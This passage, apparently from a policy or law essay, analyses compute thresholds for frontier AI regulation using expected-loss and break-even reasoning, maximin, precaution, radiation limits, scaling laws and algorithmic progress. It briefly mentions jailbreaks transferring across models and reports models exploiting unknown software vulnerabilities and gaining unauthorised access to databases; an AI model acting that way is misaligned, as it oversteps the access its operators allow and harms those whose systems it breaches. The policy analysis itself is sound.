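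The first three conditions must together hold strongly enough for the loss averted to exceed the cost. A crude threshold may be good enough if the duty is cheap and effective, but an expensive duty requires a threshold that covers few harmless models.

### Separating dangerous models from harmless ones

A threshold with high sensitivity helps identify dangerous models only if it covers a smaller share of harmless ones. Suppose a lower threshold still covered four of the five dangerous models but also covered 36 of the 45 harmless ones. It would catch 80 percent of each group, so a model above it would be no more likely to be dangerous than any other. The rule would be worthwhile only when V exceeded 10, just as if the regulator had picked models at random. Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. A procedure that succeeds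 against 90 percent of unsafe models cannot help distinguish them from safe ones if it also succeeds against 90 percent of safe models.

A threshold that makes fewer mistakes can still be worse. The original threshold classifies 41 of the 50 models correctly. A regulator who called every model harmless would classify 45 correctly but miss all five dangerous ones. Rousson and Zumbrunn show how large the gap between accuracy and usefulness can be, using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30 percent of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They predicted these deaths from six characteristics, including age and blood pressure, and chose the cut-off with the highest combined rate of correct predictions for those who died of the disease and those who did not. Treating people according to that cut-off was better than treating everyone or no one only when the assumed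 harms of the two kinds of error were close to the values that suited it.

A regulator choosing where to put the threshold should instead consider what covering the next few models would add. If lowering the threshold would catch the fifth dangerous model along with 12 more harmless ones, the added burden is 13 units, so the change is worthwhile when V exceeds 13. Heim and Koessler describe the same choice for real models. They write that a threshold above the current frontier covers only the few models whose capabilities are hardest to predict, while one below it adds a "margin of safety".

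### Whether the duty works

Estimates of how much harm AI safeguards would avert come mostly from expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 successful general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With two safeguards in place, the latter estimate fell to 0.4 percent. The safeguards would avert about 68 percent of the total risk, or nearly 90 percent of the part that AI had added.

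Those figures are encouraging, but they apply to strong measures. One was to keep frontier models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The other was a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products, rather than AI developers, to screen their customers and orders. A law that required only a safety report would presumably avert much less. The forecasters also misjudged timing. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

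Merger law offers better evidence about reporting duties, because economists can compare outcomes on either side of a threshold. American companies must notify the government of planned mergers above a certain size, which gives officials time to object. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied about 4,000 ownership changes at kidney dialysis centres between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which were exempt from notification. Exemption made enforcement about 90 percent less likely. After exempt mergers that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent. Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in extra government costs, excluding companies' compliance costs.

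This is good evidence that a duty to report can prevent harm, but also that a size threshold can miss a great deal of it, because a merger can fall below the threshold even when it combines the only two clinics in town. But the antitrust authorities could reliably judge the cases they saw, which AI regulators largely cannot. Among reportable dialysis mergers, they forced sales in close to 90 percent of those that would have created highly concentrated markets, and almost never intervened in those that barely changed competition. They also had the legal power to stop a merger. A report on an AI model will prevent less harm if officials cannot tell whether the model is dangerous or cannot do anything about it.

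A duty can even make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it for customers. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. In an invented example that fits the simplest version of the model, suppose each earns revenue equal to the product's final safety level and pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist still earns a small profit, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

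In the model, regulating both companies at an adequate level solves the problem. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the finished product 1.2, safety improves and both companies earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its share. The American state laws apply to the developers of large models, so they do not create this problem. But the model shows that the averted share can be negative. If a badly designed duty raised the risk from each covered dangerous model from 2 to 3 percent, the chance of a safe outcome in the main example would fall to 86.8 percent, and a more accurate threshold would lower it further.

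### How developers respond

Companies adjust to regulatory thresholds. In 2001 the US government raised the threshold for reporting a merger from $10 million in assets to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero and that mergers between competitors rose sharply. Other kinds of merger did not rise in the same way, which suggests that the old rule had deterred companies from proposing harmful deals. Counting only the deals that officials blocked would therefore have understated how many harmful mergers the reporting rule prevented.

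Banks sometimes stay small to avoid regulation. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) uses the number of American banks clustered just below the size thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, to estimate what the regulation costs them. The more growth a bank gives up to stay below a threshold, the more expensive it must expect regulation to be. A cluster of AI models trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would similarly indicate how expensive developers expect regulation to be, but with so few models near that figure, it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

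Such a cluster would not show that a threshold had failed. Suppose that the developers of two dangerous models in the example cut their training compute to avoid the duty, and that the smaller models are harmless as a result. Three dangerous models remain, two of them covered by the threshold, and the chance of a safe outcome is 0.99^2 × 0.98, or 96.0 percent. That is higher than the 94.1 percent when nobody avoided the rule. Avoidance is a problem only if the smaller models are still dangerous, as in the case that gave 92.2 percent.

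### Better alternatives

An obvious alternative is to regulate danger directly. Wickelgren (2024), in *A Framework for Understanding When Simple Rules Make Sense*, compares this with using a proxy. Let a proxy agree with the law's real goal with probability q, and let a company judge correctly with probability b whether it complies with the proxy. By following the proxy, the company then serves the goal with probability

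q × b + (1 − q) × (1 − b).

The second term covers cases in which two mistakes cancel out. The proxy is a better guide than the goal if the sum of the terms is higher than the company's chance of judging the goal correctly. Speed limits easily meet this condition, because drivers can read a speedometer but tend to overestimate how safely they drive. Market-share limits in antitrust law do not meet it, because companies usually know whether a deal will let them raise prices, while lawyers can argue for years over how to define the market.

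Compute, like speed, is easier to measure than market share. In the invented example q is 0.82, and if developers can tell whether they are above the threshold 99 percent of the time, the formula gives 81 percent. The threshold would then be the better guide unless developers could recognise dangerous models with more than 81 percent accuracy. But Wickelgren's comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it cannot replace the expected-loss rule where missing a dangerous model is far worse than examining a harmless one. He also had in mind laws that punish companies for breaking them, so his test is more relevant to a ceiling than to a filter.

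Capability tests are another alternative, and they work well combined with a threshold. Suppose a perfect test for danger costs 0.3 units per model, the duty applies only to models that fail it, and V is 10. Testing all 50 models catches all five dangerous ones and yields a net gain of 30 units. Testing only the 12 above the compute threshold catches four but yields 32.4, because it avoids 38 tests. The threshold without any test yields 28. If the test cost 0.2 units instead, testing all 50 models would yield the largest net gain of the three.

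### Correlated risks

All of these probabilities assume that models fail independently of one another. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models from different developers may share the same vulnerability. For example, researchers have found that jailbreaks of one language model often work on many others.

In the extreme case, all five dangerous models share a single flaw, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone finds it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Each model is as risky as before, but the chance of a safe outcome without any rule is now 98 percent instead of 90.4 percent, because the five failures happen together or not at all. If the duty makes the flaw half as likely to be usable in the four covered models, the chance is still 98 percent, because anyone who finds the flaw can use the fifth model. The threshold therefore adds nothing, whereas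 it added almost four percentage points when the risks were independent. The chance rises to 99 percent only if the threshold also covers the fifth model.

The expected number of failures still falls from 0.10 to 0.06, as it did when the risks were independent, so the expected-loss rule gives the same result as before if each additional failure adds damage. If the first failure does all the damage, covering four models out of five averts no loss, and V has to be calculated for the group instead of for each model.

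The duty's successes may also be correlated across models. Halving the risk could mean that the required assessment has a 50 percent chance of working perfectly on all four covered models and a 50 percent chance of failing on all of them. If the models' risks are independent, the chance of a safe outcome is then 94.2 percent, almost the same as before. This is the average of 98 percent if the assessment works and 90.4 percent if it does not, so a regulator could learn a great deal by checking the method on a few models first.

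Shared flaws can also make a threshold more effective than its coverage suggests. If an assessment of one large model has a 50 percent chance of exposing the common flaw, and every developer then repairs it, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 98 to 99 percent, even though four of the five dangerous models were never assessed. The other developers can repair the flaw only if someone tells them about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends channels for passing vulnerability reports to everyone who may need to act on them, including developers of models that nobody has examined.

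## Justifying a threshold when the probabilities are unknown

The expected-loss rule needs the probability that a model will lead to a catastrophe, and nobody knows it. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that some questions, such as the prospect of a European war, have "no scientific basis" for a calculable probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, borrows a reply from Milton Friedman, that policymakers cannot avoid using one. People may say they cannot put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still go to work, and they would stay at home if they thought an attack likely. A legislature that declines to regulate AI likewise acts as if the danger is small.

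This shows that every decision implies a probability, or at least a limit on one. That probability may be poorly founded, since a commuter may have no better reason for hers than habit. But one can work out what probability a decision implies and then ask whether anyone could defend it.

### Break-even analysis

Economists call this procedure break-even analysis. Let R be the chance that the models above a compute threshold cause a catastrophe if no rule applies, L the loss from that catastrophe, C a duty's total cost and a, as before, the share of the risk that it averts. Rearranging the expected-loss rule shows that the duty is worthwhile when

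R > C / (a × L).

In the invented example, 12 models exceed the threshold, and an assessment costs $1 million per model and halves the risk. Suppose also that a short report costs $50,000 per model and reduces the risk by a twentieth, and that a ban costs $100 million per model in lost benefits and eliminates the risk.

| Duty on the 12 models | Total cost | Break-even R if L is $1 billion | Break-even R if L is $1 trillion |
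|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $0.6 million | 1.2% | 0.0012% |
| Assessment | $12 million | 2.4% | 0.0024% |
| Ban | $1.2 billion | None: the ban costs more than the catastrophe | 0.12% |

If the loss would be $1 billion, assessments are worth their cost when R is above 2.4 percent. A regulator who is sure only that R lies between 3 and 30 percent can therefore require them, and if the range is 0.1 to 1 percent, she can decline. She needs to know more only if the range includes 2.4 percent. If the loss would be $1 trillion, a legislator who rejects assessments because of their cost is implying that R is below about one in 42,000, and should be able to explain why.

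At that larger loss, the ban is better than the assessment only if R exceeds 0.24 percent. A range of probabilities that easily justifies assessing large models may therefore leave it unclear whether to ban them.

The weakness is that *a* is hardly better known than *R*. If a duty might avert no harm, no value of *R* guarantees that the duty is worthwhile.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people think that under deep uncertainty we can't give even a range of probabilities. They may prefer maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls defended it for choosing principles of justice, but only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

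Applied literally, maximin favors having no compute threshold, although it sounds like an argument for a strict one. Without a rule, the worst outcome is a catastrophe. With an assessment duty, the worst outcome is a catastrophe plus $12 million spent on assessments, because a smaller model might cause it or an assessor might miss the danger. With a ban above the threshold, the worst outcome is a catastrophe caused by a smaller model, plus $1.2 billion in lost benefits. The ban has the best worst outcome only if it makes the catastrophe impossible. Justifying it by maximin therefore requires proof that only models above the threshold can cause the catastrophe, and a probabilistic justification is meant to avoid the need for that proof.

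Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics. Every available policy leaves some chance of disaster, so maximin, which compares options only by their worst cases, gives a policymaker no way to choose among them. When an option does remove the worst case, maximin can be far too cautious. In his example, a regulator following maximin would have to reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, because there is a 0.001 percent chance that it has a serious long-term defect that the trials missed.

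The legal scholar Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows exceptions, including cases where the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable, but cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing in those cases. A ceiling also has trouble meeting Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, since they care a great deal about the medicines and other benefits that a forbidden model might have produced. An inexpensive reporting requirement meets this condition more easily, but it hardly needs maximin to justify it.

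### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under a mild one, lack of proof does not justify inaction. This is enough to rebut the claim that governments may not regulate large models until somebody proves them dangerous, but it gives no reason to choose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP over 10^25, or a ban over a reporting requirement. Under a stronger version, governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody can estimate their probability.

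Phillips-Robins reports Sunstein's criticism that the strong version forbids both action and inaction. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it. Missile defences might make nuclear war less deadly or provoke an arms race. Similarly, a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP might prevent a model that helps someone build a weapon, but it might also prevent one that helps defenders repair software before criminals attack it, so a regulator who must avoid every serious risk can neither adopt the ban nor refuse it.

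Phillips-Robins objects to limiting the principle to threats above some level of plausibility, because the right level differs from case to case. A 0.01 percent risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001 percent risk of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Setting the levels requires numbers, and a regulator who has them might as well use them to compare costs and benefits. He seems right about choosing between policies, but the mild version of the principle is still useful for deciding who must justify their position, because it stops a lack of evidence from automatically favoring the status quo.

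### What reports and tests are worth

A government that does not know R can pay to learn more about it. Suppose L is $1 trillion and R is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent. A ban costing $1.2 billion yields an average net gain of $8.8 billion if the risk is high and an average net loss of $1.1 billion if it is low. Let q be the chance that the risk is high. A government that had to decide today should ban the models only if q exceeds 1.1 / (8.8 + 1.1), or about 11 percent.

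Suppose that assessments costing $12 million would reveal the true risk but would not themselves prevent any harm. If q is 5 percent, a government without assessments would not ban the models. With them, it would impose the ban only if the risk proved high, for an average gain of 0.05 × $8.8 billion, or $440 million. The assessments repay their cost whenever q is between 0.14 percent and about 99 percent, so the government has good reason to require them even if it knows almost nothing about q.

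Real assessments are less informative. If they detect a high risk only half the time, and raise a false alarm 2 percent of the time when the risk is low, q must be at least 0.8 percent. The assessments are worth nothing if alarms are equally common whether the risk is high or low, or if the government would do the same thing whatever it learned.

Waiting for evidence is expensive when the government would otherwise have acted. If these figures are yearly and q is 50 percent, an immediate ban gains an average of $3.85 billion a year. A government that waits a year for a perfect assessment gives up that amount once. It also avoids the possibility of an unnecessary ban, which saves an average of $0.55 billion in each later year, so it needs seven years to recover what it gave up.

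### When the feared loss is enormous

A serious objection to all these calculations is that they can justify any threshold, at any cost, if the assumed catastrophe is large enough, because the break-even probability falls as L rises. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. With that figure, the ban on 12 models is worthwhile if R exceeds one in 500,000. A ban on all 50, including the small ones, would need a risk of only one in 120,000.

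Posner's example was the particle accelerator, which some scientists had suggested had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone would have justified banning accelerators. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, because anyone can extract a concession by threatening a terrible enough outcome.

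Ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to defend. Phillips-Robins starts with a policy that will almost certainly save a million lives, which is clearly better than one that will certainly save a single life. A slightly less certain policy that would save vastly more people seems better still. After enough such steps, the policy has almost no chance of success and an astronomical payoff. Anyone who rejects that last policy has to say which step was the mistake.

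The economist Martin Weitzman found that expected losses can become infinite even for a plausible threat such as global warming. Climate scientists gave a 90 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which implies about a 5 percent chance of more than five. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the probabilities follow a normal distribution, but if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly likely, the chance of more than ten degrees exceeds 1 percent. Under common assumptions about how much people dislike risk, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Phillips-Robins replies that extinction limits the loss, but he admits that the result then depends heavily on the value chosen for that limit.

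One reply from defenders of thresholds is that a rule should be compared with its alternatives. If a ban averts no more risk than an assessment, the ban is worse by the difference in cost, however large L is. Similarly, no value of L can justify a duty that averts no risk. But if a ban averts even slightly more risk than an assessment, a large enough L still favors the ban.

Counting lost benefits achieves more, provided that the count includes lost protection. Suppose that a ban averts a share a of R but raises the chance of some other catastrophe of the same size by δ, because nobody built the model that would have helped to stop a pandemic. The ban's net value is

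(a × R − δ) × L − C.

If δ is larger than a × R, raising L makes the ban worse. An enormous L therefore justifies only rules that reduce the total chance of catastrophe. This answers the objection in logic, but in practice a regulator may have to compare two tiny probabilities that she cannot estimate.

Preferring cheap and reversible duties limits the damage if the fear is unfounded. It does not refute the objection, since people can imagine an unlimited number of dangers, and cheap duties against each would soon add up to a large expense. Cheap duties may also be too weak if the danger is real.

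The remaining reply is to require a plausible mechanism. Phillips-Robins points out that a claim to save ten lives may be believable, while a claim to save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. On some models of how people should update their beliefs, the probability falls faster than the claimed payoff grows, so the expected value goes down. He would have agencies start with numbers but also give a persuasive explanation in words whenever the numbers rest on a minute chance of an enormous loss. This requirement is vague, and he himself asks how plausible is plausible enough. Still, it distinguishes AI from the strangelet case, because finding software vulnerabilities is a known step towards a cyberattack, and Mythos reportedly found thousands. But a plausible account of how AI could lead to a cyberattack does not justify a compute threshold unless it also explains why models above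 the threshold are more likely to contribute to one.

### Radiation limits

American nuclear regulators have set radiation limits for decades without proof that the doses they regulate cause harm. They start by distinguishing two kinds of injury. Radiation damages tissue such as skin only above a certain dose, so a limit below that dose prevents the injury. Radiation also causes cancer, which occurs at random, and a higher dose makes it more likely but no more severe.

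For cancer, regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which

added risk = k × dose

for some constant k. Half the dose carries half the added risk, and only a dose of zero carries none.

Most of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from higher doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, but below about 10 rem the increase can't be distinguished from the background rate of cancer. (A rem is a unit of dose adjusted for how much biological damage each type of radiation does.) *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, explains that about 20 percent of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers anyway, which makes a few extra deaths very hard to detect.

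Suppose for illustration that each rem adds 0.05 percentage points to that 20 percent. To detect the effect of 10 rem, researchers would need about 51,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Each tenfold cut in dose multiplies the required sample by a hundred, so they would need about 5 million people in each group for 1 rem and about 500 million for a tenth of a rem. When the NRC last overhauled its standards, in 1991, it conceded that cancer from very low doses was "not firmly established". It adopted LNT as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a safe dose either.

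The NRC's main limits are 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. The 1991 limit for workers was meant to keep the risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. It therefore marks a risk the NRC was willing to accept, not a dose at which harm begins. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, shared the NRC's model of harm but recommended a stricter average of 2 rem a year for workers, which the NRC declined to adopt.

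Below the limits, the ALARA principle has required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics have attacked both ALARA and the LNT model. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. It rejected them in 2021 for lack of compelling evidence. President Trump reopened the question in a May 2025 executive order, stating that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). He directed the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

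The NRC's proposal keeps the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The agency found no alternative model ready for use in regulation and no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that such a dose, if it exists, is no higher than 1 rem. That is well below the existing limit for workers, so a limit based on it might have been stricter.

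However, the proposal would drop ALARA. The NRC argues that operators had come to reduce doses whenever they could, without "a reasonable stopping point". *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) describes the replacement. Operators would have to train workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the doses of individuals above 0.5 rem. Further protection can be judged by its cost, using an example value of $5,200 for each person-rem averted. A $50,000 robot that spares each of 20 workers 0.1 rem a year averts 2 person-rem a year, worth $10,400, so it is justified if it lasts five years but not four.

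The American Nuclear Society had also complained that operators were minimising doses instead of weighing costs and benefits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change, according to Zhang. The NRC says the main dose limits would stay the same, but people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now, according to Pappas (2026) in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Public comment closed on 31 August 2026.

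The NRC's objections to ALARA show how precaution can lack a stopping point. If no dose is safe, every further reduction has some expected benefit, and an anxious operator can always do more. Putting a dollar value on each person-rem avoided tells the operator when to stop. The precedent also shows that a regulator can defend a numerical limit without claiming that lower doses are harmless, and can use low thresholds to trigger training and monitoring while applying the strictest rule only at a much higher one.

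The comparison with AI fails because regulators cannot estimate the constant k for compute. Radiation regulators have data on cancer at high doses and know that no dose means no added risk, so they estimate between two known points. AI regulators have no record of catastrophes at any level of compute, and their most important question concerns models larger than any yet built. They cannot say how much risk another 10^25 FLOP adds, so they cannot put a price on averting it. A given dose of radiation also does the same damage every year, while algorithmic progress lets developers do more with a given amount of compute. And doses add up across people, but ten small training runs do not necessarily carry the same risk as one large one. Radiation limits show that regulation without proof of harm can be reasonable, but they do not justify any particular FLOP threshold.

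### The evidence dilemma

AI regulators therefore need evidence that does not yet exist about models that change quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that delays may leave people exposed to serious risks. By the time the report was published in November 2026, models had already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to databases.

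California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had proposed this approach. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) call the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

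Such reporting duties are easier to justify than prohibitions, whether large models turn out to be harmless or dangerous. If the models are harmless, developers have done some unnecessary paperwork, and their reports help show legislators that they should relax the duty. A mistaken ban does far more damage and is harder to detect, because it stops developers from training the models that would have proved harmless. If the models are dangerous, the reports give officials a reason to act and some idea of what to address.

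This advantage depends on the evidence being reliable and arriving in time. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise and benefit from reassuring results, and Ziosi and her colleagues say that California still needs stronger independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. If the first convincing evidence of danger would be the catastrophe itself, reports cannot replace a limit. Officials also have to be willing to change the rule. A legislature can make that more likely by deciding beforehand which findings would lead it to tighten the rule and which would lead to repeal.

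## How well training compute predicts capability

In the invented example, a compute threshold covered four of the five dangerous models and only eight of the 45 harmless ones. A real threshold can separate models that well only if training compute predicts what they can do. When one developer uses one training method, compute predicts a model's average skill with text very reliably. It predicts particular abilities less reliably, and it is even less reliable for predicting which of two models is more capable when different companies built them in different ways.

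### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and its training compute. The simplest version for compute is

L = E + k / C^α

Here C is training compute and L is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text after its first stage of training. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word. Researchers estimate E, k and α by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to the results.

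If α is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable loss, L − E, by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and going on to 10^27 removes about a fifth of the remainder. The curve is smooth, so its shape gives no reason to put a threshold at 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25.

Developers find scaling laws very useful. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But scaling laws summarise past experiments and are less firmly established than laws of physics. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents are not universal, and that even the form of the equation may depend partly on how researchers fit it.

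Loss is also an average over a large body of text, most of it mundane. A regulator cares about a few abilities, such as finding a flaw in an operating system, which may not improve at the same rate as the average. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it finishes in 8 percent, and at 99 percent in 61 percent. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see almost no successes and then a sharp rise, even though accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

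Heim and Koessler give this as one reason for apparent jumps in capability. They add that a smoother measure, like accuracy per step in this example, might forecast the jump, but that finding the right measure is hard. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although further scaling reversed several of those results. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes recent attempts to predict benchmark scores directly, and criticizes one approach for ignoring systematic differences between model families. A curve fitted to one company's models may therefore predict another's poorly.

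### The dispute in 2024

When the first thresholds appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether compute predicted capability well enough for lawmaking. Heim and Koessler thought it did, if used as a filter. Compute can be measured before training, and they thought it would be hard to evade. A company can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making the product worse, but if it cuts training compute and keeps its methods the same, it gets a weaker model. A high threshold would also exempt most small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

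They did not claim much precision, because compute is linked to risk only through loss and capability, and every link is imperfect. If each of these three links has a correlation of 0.9, and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. If each link has a correlation of 0.7, the result is about 0.34.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought the link between compute and risk was too weak to legislate on, calling it "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that policymakers overestimate anyone's ability to predict which abilities emerge at which scale. She pointed out that no deployed model then met the criteria in President Biden's order, so the threshold rested on a belief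 about future models.

Her company, Cohere, made a similar case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which lists ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute, such as removing duplicates from the training data. It also gives examples of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute than the parameter counts suggest, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, despite being more than twenty times as large. Llama still performed better with less compute, and it came out only seven months later.

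Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, since a filter need not measure each model's risk. They are right, but even a filter depends on the correlation she doubted.

Developments since 2024 support Hooker's view of how fast the relationship between compute and capability would change. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual, and they left later training stages out of their count. Within about a year, developers were getting large gains from those stages. Hooker's point about the empty category is weaker now, since CSIS could name three models above 10^26 FLOP by May 2026. One of compute's main attractions is that outsiders could verify it, but this mostly does not happen yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British systems all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent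 technical check.

### Algorithmic progress

Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was roughly five to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the same period than better methods did.

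Later estimates vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmarks to measure capability and estimated an annual gain of four or five times, depending on which model family supplied the baseline, with intervals that together range from no gain to tenfold. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers only the core learning algorithm and finds a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30 percent a year. At the high end, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls, by whatever means.

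A regulator cares about the total fall in the compute required for a capability, whatever its source. If that compute falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ today will take C₀ / g^t in t years. The table uses C₀ = 10^26 FLOP.

| Annual factor g | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 8.8 years |
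| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

President Biden chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If g has been 3 since then, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^26 model of 2023 with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 in 2023. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to more capable models over time, and a dangerous capability that first appears above it will later be possible below it. For a capability that first appears at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, this takes about 15 months if g is 3 and about four months if g is 60.

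As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore become both more overinclusive and more underinclusive, as companies train more models above it and learn to build dangerous ones below it.

Most measurements of algorithmic progress also come from models far smaller than those the laws cover. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. But the test used a ten-millionth of the compute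 at the American threshold, and some methods improve efficiency only at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated to about 91 times at the scale where the transformer was first used.

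Efficiency gains that grow with scale make g harder to estimate from small experiments, but they strengthen the case for ranking models by compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. The larger run already used 100,000 times as much compute as the smaller one. With the new method, its effective compute is about 360,000 times that of the smaller run, so this kind of progress widens the gap between large and small developers.

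Old estimates may also be too low for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on code from its own codebase had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the four years before. Larger training runs could account for some of the acceleration.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Unlike algorithmic progress in pretraining, reasoning training changes the basic method of training a model. After pretraining, a developer has the model attempt many problems and rewards the successful attempts, which teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering.

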